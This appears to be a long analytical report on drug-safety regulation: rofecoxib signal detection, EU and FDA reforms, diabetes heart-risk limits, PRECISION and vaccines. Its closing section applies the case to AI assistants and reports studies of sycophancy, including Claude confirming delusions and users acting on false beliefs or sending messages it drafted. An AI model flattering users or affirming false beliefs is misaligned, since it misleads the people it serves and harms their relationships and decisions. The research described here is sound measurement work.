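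*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) describes a test of this method on old records from nine American health plans. The researchers chose five pairs of a drug and a harm with a known connection, and two pairs with none. Rofecoxib was one of the drugs. The method detected four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no alarm about the other two pairs. If monitoring had begun when rofecoxib was launched in May 1999, that range would run from June 2000 to August 2002.

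Two negative controls are too few to establish the system's false alarm rate. If a quarter of harmless pairs set off an alarm, there would still be a 56% chance that neither of the two tested would do so.

### How soon would records have flagged rofecoxib?

Researchers have since rerun the rofecoxib case with data from several countries. Their answers depend heavily on the method:

| Records and method | First signal |
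|---|---|
| European network, users compared with non-users | Third quarter of 2000 |
| Denmark, case-time-control study | 1.5 years after launch |
| Britain, case-crossover study | 2 years after launch |
| Britain, nested case-control study | 3 years after launch |
| Denmark, cohort study | 3.5 years after launch |

The European result is the least convincing. Patadia and colleagues used databases covering 30 million people in four countries and found a relative risk of 4.5 (2.84 to 6.72) by the third quarter of 2000. It fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001 and later settled around 2. They acknowledged that their method did not correct for differences between users and non-users.

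Those differences probably account for much of the signal. In 2000 the databases recorded 49 heart attacks over 5,562 person-years on rofecoxib, or about 8.8 per 1,000 person-years. A relative risk of 4.5 implies a rate of about 2 per 1,000 among people not taking the drug. That is plausible for the general population, which is much younger and healthier than people with arthritis, so a harmless painkiller given to the same patients might well have produced a signal too. The records would also have taken six to twelve months to reach analysts, which would have delayed the European signal until 2001.

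Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records, which include smoking and weight data that insurance claims usually lack. Their nested case-control study compared 3,218 patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar rofecoxib users who had none of these. After two years, the relative risk for current users was 1.48, but the confidence interval (0.95 to 2.32) still included 1. After three years, the estimate was similar, at 1.46, and the interval had narrowed to 1.18 to 1.81. Over the drug's whole time on the market, the relative risk was only 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29).

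Most of this pattern is due to the amount of data. The signal took three years to appear because a single British database had too few events before then. A larger database would have shown the same difference sooner.

The case-crossover study found a signal a year earlier by comparing each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before a heart attack with their use in up to four earlier three-month periods. If rofecoxib triggers heart attacks, patients should be more likely to have been taking it just before one than in the earlier periods. A patient's sex, genes and long-standing illnesses are the same in every period, so they cannot distort the comparison.

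A drug's growing popularity can inflate its apparent risk in a case-crossover study, because the comparison periods always come first, when fewer people are taking a new drug. If 10% of patients took a harmless drug in the earlier period and 20% took it in the later one, for reasons unrelated to their hearts, the method would give a relative risk of about 2.25. Rofecoxib use was climbing rapidly in its first two years, so the study's early relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25) is probably much too high. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that rising use inflates such estimates.

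A case-time-control study corrects for growth in a drug's use by measuring that growth among people who did not have a heart attack and dividing it out. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that Abbasi and colleagues used this design on Danish records and found the signal after a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for a conventional cohort study. This finding makes the case for an early signal considerably stronger than it would be with the British case-crossover result alone.

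The British records also disagreed with VIGOR and several other studies of patient records, which had suggested that the risk appeared earlier and that it was larger at high doses. In the British records, the risk was no greater at 25 mg or more a day than at lower doses, and the nested case-control study found no clear increase in patients who had used the drug continuously for less than three months. Moslemzadeh and colleagues had to guess the dose for patients told to take the drug as needed, which may have blurred the differences between doses.

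### What an early signal would have been worth

The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000, 13 months after approving rofecoxib. The agency would not have had any of the signals in the table before then, given the delay in obtaining European records. Brownstein and colleagues reported an earlier warning, from January 2000, but it was based on a rise in Boston heart attack admissions too large for rofecoxib to explain.

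Sentinel would probably not have discovered the risk, but it could have helped the FDA interpret VIGOR. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients in the comparison group, and health records were well suited to testing that claim. A comparison of naproxen users with similar people taking no NSAID would need only about 56 events to have a 90% chance of detecting the 58% reduction in thrombotic events that Merck's explanation required. At a background rate of 10 events per 1,000 person-years, that means about 7,900 person-years of data, which were probably available because naproxen had been on sale for decades.

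An analyst could have run that comparison within weeks of receiving the VIGOR results, well before most of the naproxen studies were published. The comparison would not have needed perfect adjustment for smoking or aspirin, because errors of 10% or 20% are too small to obscure a 58% reduction.

Records would have been less decisive about the standard dose, where the suspected increase in risk was a few tens of per cent. If earlier heart disease triples the risk of a heart attack, and 40% of the drug's users have it compared with 20% of the comparison group, a harmless drug will appear to raise the risk by 29%. With 600,000 person-years on the drug, the confidence interval would be very narrow and would exclude the true result of no increase.

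Analysts can adjust for heart disease if doctors have recorded it. Insurance claims contain little information on smoking or weight, and they miss most of the aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen that people buy without a prescription. The British records included smoking and weight but not those purchases. These gaps matter less when researchers compare two drugs given for the same complaint than when they compare a drug's users with people who don't take it.

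### The European reform

The European Union adopted its own reform in December 2010, and it took effect in July 2012. The reform created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) at the European Medicines Agency. PRAC assesses the safety of medicines before and after approval, and its members include representatives of doctors and patients.

Europe thereby went further than the United States in giving safety specialists their own forum. PRAC makes recommendations, not final decisions. For drugs licensed for the whole Union, its advice goes to the committee that judges whether medicines should be approved. But PRAC publishes its recommendations, so that committee cannot quietly ignore them, as FDA managers could with advice from the Office of Drug Safety.

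European regulators can make a safety study a condition of a drug's licence or demand one later. PRAC reviews the study plan before the work starts and the results when it ends. Like the American law, these powers were meant to prevent a company from leaving an important question unanswered because it saw no commercial reason to investigate.

The reform also introduced a symbol like the one the Institute of Medicine had recommended and Congress had left out. Since 2013, the leaflets of medicines under additional monitoring, including those with a new active ingredient, have carried an inverted black triangle, normally for five years. The triangle is meant to encourage doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. This may help with rare reactions, but a doctor who sees no reason to connect a heart attack with a painkiller still will not report it.

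PRAC soon returned to a question regulators had left unsettled in 2005, which was how much heart risk the older NSAIDs carried. In 2013 it concluded that diclofenac's heart risk was similar to that of the COX-2 inhibitors and recommended the same restrictions, which ruled the drug out for people with established heart disease. In 2015 it advised that patients with serious heart disease should avoid ibuprofen doses of 2,400 mg a day or more, but it found no increase in risk at doses up to 1,200 mg a day. European doctors therefore received specific advice about individual older drugs, while the FDA continued to give all NSAIDs other than aspirin much the same warning.

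The diclofenac decision also closed, after eight years, the gap that European regulators had left in 2005 by restricting only the COX-2 inhibitors.

### How well the reforms have worked

Studies that the FDA orders may take years to start or finish. In a 2017 New England Journal of Medicine article, Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed about 600 studies that companies had taken on after FDA approvals in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, just over half were complete and about a fifth had not started. Some were voluntary commitments, and some questions take many years to answer, so an unfinished study was not always late. But rofecoxib was on sale for only five years and four months, so a trial that had not started by then would have been too late to help the patients taking it.

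Side-effect reports have remained the FDA's main source of new suspicions. In the BMJ in 2022, Meera Dhodapkar, Joseph Ross (who had pooled Merck's rofecoxib trials) and their colleagues examined possible harms that the FDA had identified from these reports. Of 76 such cases from 2014 and 2015 that the agency had resolved, they found a relevant Sentinel analysis for only four, and none of the four supported the FDA's action.

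That is a poor result for a system built to cover 100 million people, but the sample was bound to make Sentinel look less useful. The researchers started from suspicions raised by reports, many of them about rare reactions that are readily detected that way. They could not count harms first found through Sentinel, or false alarms that it had kept from becoming regulatory matters.

Dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, is an example of the second kind. After approving it in 2010, the FDA soon received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, an older drug with the same purpose. The comparison was badly misleading because doctors had known about warfarin's bleeding risk for decades and had little reason to report it. When the FDA checked the records in Sentinel's pilot system, bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users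 of warfarin. That analysis adjusted for few differences between the two groups. A larger study of Medicare patients later found more stomach and bowel bleeding on dabigatran, but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain.

Money and staff still limit what the FDA can do with its powers. HHS reported that the 2007 Act authorised more spending on drug safety from taxes and company fees. The Institute of Medicine had preferred taxes, because fees already paid for more than half of the drug centre's work and came with conditions that favoured fast approvals. By the early 2020s, fees paid for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

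In 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors, but this assurance did not cover the lawyers, data specialists and administrators whom reviewers depend on when they order a study or negotiate a label change.

Both agencies have continued to build up their data. In August 2025 the FDA began publishing side-effect reports daily instead of quarterly. Outsiders can now see suspected side effects sooner, though the data still miss heart attacks that nobody reports. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency set up DARWIN EU, a network for running studies on health records across the continent. Its coordinating centre is at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, where several of Patadia's colleagues had worked on the rofecoxib reconstruction. By 2025 its partners held records on well over 100 million people. Like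 Sentinel, the network sends queries to its partners and receives totals.

Regulators can use these networks to check for risks they already suspect. That would have been enough for rofecoxib, since the FDA's medical reviewers had looked for heart problems before approval and VIGOR gave them a reason to look again. Searching every new drug for every common illness is much harder, because in a large database small differences between patients will produce statistically significant false alarms. In March 2026 Moslemzadeh and colleagues were still urging regulators to analyze health records routinely as part of drug monitoring.

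## Whether drug rules tolerate less risk when more people are exposed

The 2007 Act requires the FDA to consider how many people are likely to take a new drug when it decides whether the drug needs a risk strategy. It does not require a widely used drug to be safer for each user. Regulators could accept less risk per user when a drug is widely used, or they could keep the same limit and demand better evidence that the drug stays within it. The FDA's 2008 rules for diabetes drugs show its choice most clearly because they set a numerical limit on acceptable heart risk.

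### The argument from the individual patient

Total benefit and total harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, so that number alone does not change the balance between them. If a drug prevents five serious stomach bleeds per 1,000 users a year and causes three equally bad heart attacks, banning it would prevent 30,000 heart attacks a year among ten million users but allow 50,000 more bleeds.

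A risk limit that fell as sales rose would also have odd effects. The more popular of two equally good drugs for the same illness would face the stricter standard. If a competitor launched a near-identical drug and took half the market, both drugs might meet the standard, even though the total harm would be the same.

Some safety rules tolerate less risk when more people could die. A Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people or more. For 100 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10 million, so it falls a hundredfold when the deaths rise tenfold. The usual justification is that one large accident does more damage to a community than many small ones. This applies less well to a drug, whose victims fall ill one at a time across a whole country.

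### What changes with volume

With a new drug, nobody knows the benefit and the harm exactly, and a mistake costs more when more people take it.

Suppose experts see a 20% chance that a drug causes three extra heart attacks per 1,000 person-years with no benefit to offset them, and that a trial would settle the question three years earlier than waiting would. If 10,000 people take the drug, the trial prevents 18 heart attacks on average (0.2 × 0.003 × 10,000 × 3). If 2 million take it, the trial prevents 3,600. The trial needs the same number of participants either way, so if it costs $300 million, the cost per heart attack prevented is about $17 million with 10,000 users and $83,000 with 2 million.

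The best size for a trial also grows with the market, but more slowly. Let N be the number of future users and n the number of trial participants. A larger trial makes wrong decisions rarer and limits them to smaller effects, so the expected harm from wrong decisions is roughly proportional to N/n. The cost of the trial is roughly proportional to n. With a and c as constants, the total is

expected loss = aN/n + cn

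which is smallest when n = √(aN/c). A drug with 100 times as many users therefore justifies a trial about ten times as large.

Wide use can also change who takes a drug. Suppose a painkiller causes three heart attacks per 1,000 users and prevents ten bleeds per 1,000 among people prone to ulcers, but only one per 1,000 among everyone else. A million ulcer-prone users would have 7,000 fewer heart attacks and bleeds, but four million other users would have 8,000 more, for a net increase of 1,000. The heart attack risk to each user is the same as before, and the remedy is to restrict the drug to the people who benefit from it.

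The maker of alosetron (Lotronex), a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, withdrew it in 2000 because some patients had developed severe bowel complications. The FDA let it return in 2002 for women with severe symptoms. Jenkins and Seligman called it the only recent example they could recall of a drug returning after a safety withdrawal.

### Rosiglitazone and the 2008 limits

The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999, the same year as rofecoxib. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who had advised the FDA on VIGOR, and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a combined analysis of 42 trials. They found higher odds of heart attack in patients taking rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). This happens to match the relative risk of 1.43 that Joseph Ross and colleagues found for rofecoxib in placebo-controlled trials.

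An FDA background document (2018) lists three warnings that came before or at the same time as the one about rosiglitazone. In a trial published in 1970, patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died under intensive blood-sugar treatment and 203 under standard treatment.

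These findings showed a weakness in how the FDA approved diabetes drugs. Companies had to show that a drug lowered blood sugar, which should reduce damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But heart disease was the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and a drug could lower blood sugar while making heart disease worse.

In July 2008 the agency's advisers voted 14 to 2 for a long-term heart safety trial or equivalent evidence for every new diabetes drug, according to Regier, Venkat and Close (2016), in *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*. The FDA issued its limits that December. In FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the agency asked companies to have an independent committee review heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths without knowing who had taken the drug. The company then had to calculate the relative risk and its 95% confidence interval. What happened next depended on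 the upper end of that interval:

| Upper end of the interval | What the FDA expected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | A further large safety trial before the company applied for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval if the overall balance was good, then usually a trial to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually no heart trial after approval |

The figures 1.8 and 1.3 are risk margins, the relative risks that a study must rule out. Replacing the relative risk with the margin in the formula for trial size gives the number of events needed. If the drug has no effect on the heart, a company needs 122 events for a 90% chance of ruling out 1.8, and 611 events for the same chance of ruling out 1.3.

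With 122 events, the estimated relative risk must come out below about 1.26 to pass. With 611, it must come out below about 1.11. A drug that causes some harm can still pass by luck:

| True relative risk | Chance of ruling out 1.8 with 122 events | Chance of ruling out 1.3 with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.43 | 25% | below 0.1% |

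The margin of 1.8 gave weak protection on its own. The FDA added that a company should not find an estimate of 1.5 reassuring, even if the upper end of its confidence interval fell below 1.8. An interval that narrow would need about 460 events, and its lower end would be 1.25, so the increase in risk would be statistically significant.

That warning would have mattered for rofecoxib. The pooled placebo-controlled data available by September 2004 gave an interval of 1.16 to 1.76, just inside the 1.8 limit, although Ross and colleagues also counted deaths from other causes. The drug would clearly have failed the 1.3 limit. In 1999 it would probably not have reached the first step, because the six-week studies that troubled the FDA's medical officer had only 13 cardiovascular events.

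Neither limit depended on a drug's expected sales. Suppose diabetes patients have 20 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 person-years and a drug raises that rate by 10%. The drug would cause 100 extra events a year among 50,000 users and 10,000 among 5 million, but its chance of passing would be 54% in both cases.

Many more people take a drug after approval, but the drop from 1.8 to 1.3 doesn't show that the limit tightened with exposure. Every drug had to reach 1.3 eventually, however well it sold. The looser limit let patients have a drug while its company collected the remaining events. The FDA also exempted drugs for type 1 diabetes, whose patients need insulin to survive. For type 2 diabetes, it noted that several other treatments were available before patients needed insulin. How strict the rule was therefore depended on what patients would lose by waiting.

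### What the diabetes trials found and cost

The FDA had expected that many companies could meet the limits by combining the results of their ordinary trials. But Regier and colleagues report that every novel diabetes drug approved after 2008 went through a dedicated heart trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 patients.

The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the approval data for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Later heart trials of the same drugs provided much more evidence, recording 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events respectively. These trials also enrolled people with established heart disease, whom companies had often left out before.

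By October 2018, eight drugs had completed such trials. None had raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, and some had lowered it. Empagliflozin reduced the combined risk of these events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%, while liraglutide reduced the combined risk by 13%. The FDA then approved both drugs for preventing such events in some patients, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. The trials also revealed harms they were not designed to detect. Patients on saxagliptin had more hospital admissions for heart failure, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations.

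This was a large benefit from a rule meant only to exclude harm, but the trials were expensive. The first six alone enrolled almost 50,000 volunteers. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute give an estimate of $2 billion, but that covers the whole path from discovery to approval, not just a heart trial. Regier and colleagues report that Bristol-Myers Squibb left diabetes research and that other companies invested less because of high costs. A 2018 paper from the American Diabetes Association rejected the claim that the trials discouraged drug development but accepted that they raised prices (AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018)).

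Experts disagreed about whether the trials were worth the money. Nissen told Regier and colleagues that he would "fight like a demon" to keep them. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association replied that they had taught researchers little about heart disease and had used up money that could have gone to better questions, such as how the drugs compare with one another. His complaint about comparisons is fair, because doctors have to choose among drugs and most of the trials tested a drug against placebo on top of ordinary care.

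Meanwhile, the evidence against rosiglitazone weakened. *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020) traces the FDA's changing position. Advisers voted to keep the drug on sale by 22 to 1 in 2007 and by 20 to 12 in 2010, when the FDA imposed a risk strategy. European regulators suspended the drug that year. The FDA then asked for an independent review of the heart events in RECORD, a trial the manufacturer had run. It eased the restrictions in 2013 after seeing the results, and ended the risk strategy in 2015.

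The review of RECORD found a relative risk of heart attack of 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.59, which does not exclude the 43% increase reported in the 2007 analysis. Turner, who had testified against that analysis, therefore goes too far in arguing that the FDA had in effect concluded it was wrong. For heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death together, the upper end of the interval was 1.17, so rosiglitazone would have met the 1.3 limit that it had prompted.

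### From a risk limit to a minimum amount of exposure

In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even without a warning sign. They voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. Most wanted to replace the two-step process, and many preferred a single limit before approval, such as 1.5 (FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019)). A limit of 1.5 would require 256 events. A group of academics, companies and regulators had suggested keeping only the 1.3 limit, according to SPS's *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*.

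In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed something different. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) contains no general risk limit. Companies should instead have:

- at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years
- at least 600 patients with heart or blood vessel disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease.

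The agency dropped the limits because no trial had found an increased risk of heart attack or stroke. But eight drugs without a harmful one is limited evidence, because even if 31% of new diabetes drugs were harmful, there would be a 5% chance of testing eight and finding none. The eight drugs also came from only three classes, so they are weak evidence about a drug that works in a new way. The FDA kept the option of asking for enough events to exclude a particular risk if early trials raise a concern.

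If a trial had 4,000 patient-years on the drug, as many in the control group, and 10 events per 1,000 patient-years, it would record about 80 events in total for a harmless drug. The confidence interval for the relative risk would typically run from 0.65 to 1.55, and the company would have only a 24% chance of detecting a 30% increase in risk. If sicker patients raised the rate to 20 events per 1,000 patient-years, the upper end of the interval would typically be about 1.36. The draft therefore calls for roughly the same evidence as the old rule required before approval. It also drops the routine trial that followed approval.

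The FDA justified these numbers partly by how many people would take the drugs, writing that "[g]iven the prevalence of diabetes, substantial patient exposure can be expected." It used the expected exposure as a reason to ask for more patients and longer treatment, but it did not lower the risk it would accept. In its Federal Register notice (2020), it asked the public whether the number of patients or patient-years mattered more, and what the minimum should be. It received four comments. FDA's web page for *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) still marks the document as a draft.

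### The international minimum for long-term drugs

The draft's figures are far above the general standard. In 1994 American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on a guideline, ICH E1, for drugs used long-term to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. If 100 patients take a drug for a year and none has a particular serious reaction, the rule of three shows only that the reaction's yearly rate is probably below 3%.

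Rofecoxib's approval data easily exceeded that minimum. The problem was the standard itself, because meeting it could not reveal an increase in a common illness.

The guideline does call for testing a drug in more patients or for longer when there is concern that it will add to an illness already common in its users, when its benefit is small, when only a fraction of users benefit (such as healthy people taking a preventive drug), or when its benefit is measured only indirectly. Rofecoxib arguably met several of these conditions, and diabetes drugs approved for lowering blood sugar meet the last.

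That list does not include expected sales. In practice, regulators accept much smaller databases for rare-disease drugs, partly because there are too few patients to fill a large trial. In March 2005, six months after the rofecoxib withdrawal, the FDA advised companies to consider larger databases for drugs meant for healthy people and for drugs that would compete with a safe and effective alternative, and both conditions concern what the user stands to gain.

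### PRECISION

The trial that Jenkins and Seligman wanted from Pfizer shows how the FDA treated a painkiller that already had millions of users. Nissen led the trial, called PRECISION, which began in 2006, and he and his colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2016. They assigned 24,081 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to celecoxib, ibuprofen or naproxen, and gave everyone a drug to protect the stomach.

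The trial aimed to show that celecoxib was not much worse than the older drugs. The estimated hazard ratio could be no higher than 1.12, and the upper end of its confidence interval no higher than 1.33. In a second analysis, which counted only events during treatment or shortly afterwards, the upper end could be as high as 1.40. The 1.33 limit is close to the 1.3 that the FDA set for diabetes drugs, regardless of how many people used them.

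The investigators first planned for 762 events, enough for 90% power in each comparison. Recruitment was slow and events were rarer than expected, so they lowered the power to 80% and the target to 580. The final count was 607 cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

| Comparison | Relative risk, all patients (95% interval) | Relative risk during treatment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
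| Celecoxib and naproxen | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| Celecoxib and ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02) |

Celecoxib passed every test, and its users also had fewer stomach complications. But 69% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug during the trial, and 27% left follow-up early. When patients stop their drugs, their risks become more alike, which makes it easier for a drug to pass a test of this kind. Patients took the drugs for an average of 20 months but were followed for 34, so a true relative risk of 1.33 during treatment might have appeared as about 1.2. The analysis of events during treatment should have revealed such a difference, but its results were slightly more favourable to celecoxib. This is reassuring, although patients who stay on a drug may differ from those who stop.

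The dose caused a longer dispute. Patients took an average of 209 mg of celecoxib a day, about half the dose that had raised heart risk 2.5 times in the polyp-prevention trial. They took 2,045 mg of ibuprofen and 852 mg of naproxen, both close to the top of the prescription range. The investigators could not raise the celecoxib dose for most participants because regulators limited osteoarthritis patients to 200 mg a day. Critics argued that the trial compared a moderate dose of one drug with high doses of two others. Defenders replied that 200 mg was the dose most patients took. Both points are right, so the result clears celecoxib at 200 mg a day but not at higher doses. In 2018, the FDA's advisers accepted that celecoxib's heart risk at 200 mg a day was comparable to that of the other two drugs.

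The margin was also wide in absolute terms. Naproxen users had about 9 events per 1,000 person-years, so a relative risk of 1.33 would have meant three more per 1,000. Bhala and colleagues found the same excess over placebo for COX-2 inhibitors in 2013. A drug with millions of users could therefore have passed the trial by chance while carrying the risk that had prompted the trial. The upper end of the observed confidence interval, 1.13, allows for only about one extra event per 1,000.

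### Vaccines for healthy infants

Regulators did apply a much stricter limit to RotaShield, an American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. Some infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. There were 5 cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 among about 4,600 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

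In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended use of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield after 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Side-effect reports could reveal the risk because intussusception is rare and tended to follow the first dose within two weeks. Early estimates put the risk as high as 1 in 2,500, and later ones put it at about 1 in 10,000. In the APPROVe trial, rofecoxib's excess cardiovascular risk was about 70 times the later estimate, at 1 in 139 for each year of treatment.

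A small expected benefit is not quite a sufficient explanation, even though few American children die of rotavirus. The disease put about 55,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. If the vaccine had prevented two thirds of these cases in a yearly birth cohort of 4 million, it would have avoided about 37,000 admissions and 13 to 40 deaths. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would have caused 400 bowel obstructions, of which perhaps half would have needed surgery and fewer than four would have been fatal. The average infant would have gained even at a risk of 1 in 2,500, which would have meant 1,600 obstructions.

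Officials therefore demanded more than a favourable average, because they were giving the vaccine to healthy babies, did not yet know how large the risk was, and feared that parents would lose confidence in other vaccines. The last reason does depend on how many people are exposed, since a programme that reaches every family can damage trust everywhere at once. The decision also did harm in poorer countries, where rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year and the vaccine would have done far more good. Their governments were reluctant to adopt a product that the United States had abandoned.

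The vaccines that replaced RotaShield help separate the effect of mass exposure from the effect of benefit. Before RotaTeq and Rotarix were licensed, their makers each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, about four times as many as in RotaShield's trials. Later monitoring found that these vaccines also cause intussusception, in 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants. The CDC still recommends them for every American baby. Some risk therefore remained acceptable despite mass use, although mass use coincided with a demand for very large trials.

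Oral polio vaccine is a better test, because the number of users stayed high while the benefit changed. The vaccine paralysed about one person for every 2.4 million doses, or roughly eight Americans a year. Officials accepted this risk while polio was a threat and for years after it stopped spreading in the United States in 1979. In 2000 they moved fully to an injected vaccine, which cannot cause polio. The number of babies had hardly changed, but the oral vaccine now offered them little benefit beyond that of the injection.

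### Which reading fits the record

The evidence suggests that regulators set roughly the same risk limit for a given benefit however many people take a drug, but demand more evidence as use grows. The FDA used a limit of 1.3 for every diabetes drug and accepted 1.33 for celecoxib. It was stricter when users were healthy or had a good alternative. Vaccines are a partial exception because officials were also protecting a programme that depends on public trust.

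The evidence regulators demand has not risen consistently with the number of people exposed. The FDA required trials with hundreds of events for new diabetes drugs, yet it kept ibuprofen on sale without a prescription based on short trials, although far more people take it. The rules also classify drugs by illness and type of user rather than by actual sales, so a company that expects a small market can meet the minimum requirements and then sell to millions.

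The 2007 Act does little about this, because the FDA needs new safety information before it can order a study, and a rise from 100,000 users to 10 million does not count as such information. Under the square-root rule, that rise would justify a trial ten times as large.

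## What the case shows about mild tendencies in widely used AI models

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude every week. Some of them ask for advice on a quarrel, an illness or a business plan, and the assistant may lean slightly towards telling them what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is a mild tendency, meaning a small, systematic lean in a model's behaviour that rarely does harm in any one conversation. Someone who quits a job after an assistant praised the idea might well have quit anyway, just as many rofecoxib users who had heart attacks would have had them without the drug.

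Graham estimated rofecoxib's toll by multiplying exposure by the background rate and the extra relative risk. AI companies can measure exposure far more precisely than anyone could count the pills patients took, but for AI models the background rate and the relative risk are mostly unknown.

### Rates without a comparison group

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

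Some of the 560,000 people might have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, so the figure is not a count of excess cases. If all of them would have, the excess is zero. If ChatGPT raised the risk of psychosis or mania by 30%, about 129,000 of them would be excess cases.

OpenAI pointed out that such symptoms exist in every society. In a 2022 US government survey, about 1.5% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had mentioned it to a chatbot in five different weeks, the weekly share would have been 0.14%, close to OpenAI's figure, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. But five weeks is a guess, because nobody knows how often people in that state confide in a chatbot.

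The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. If 0.03% of users really had symptoms of psychosis or mania in a given week, and the detection system caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.074% of users, and about two thirds of those flags would be wrong.

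Researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to classify them (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this potential.

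Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The researchers considered these rates a lower bound, since many people never return to describe what happened. That is reasonable as a count of people harmed, but the number harmed by Claude could be lower. Most often, users actively sought confirmation and built on it, and some of them would have held on to their beliefs anyway.

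The rate also varies widely by type of conversation, which the average doesn't show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the share was below 1%. When the risk from COX-2 inhibitors was similarly concentrated, European regulators kept the drugs from patients with heart disease. OpenAI takes a similar approach by sending sensitive conversations to a safer model, without affecting programmers.

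Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic had released two new models. The timing is suggestive, but as with the rise in heart attack admissions in Boston, there was no comparison group. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different kind of user may have started leaving ratings. The increase was also gradual, which fits poorly with the sudden release of a new model.

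### Trials of agreeable assistants

Randomised trials can supply the missing comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship.

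The comparison assistant makes this result hard to interpret. The paper's 2025 preprint describes a live experiment in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The first may have made people less willing to apologise, or the second may have made them more willing. VIGOR was ambiguous in the same way because it compared rofecoxib with naproxen.

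Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, users who had a single conversation about a conflict with someone did not blame that person more after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured a different outcome, so both results can be right, but this one suggests that the critical assistant may have produced part of the difference they found.

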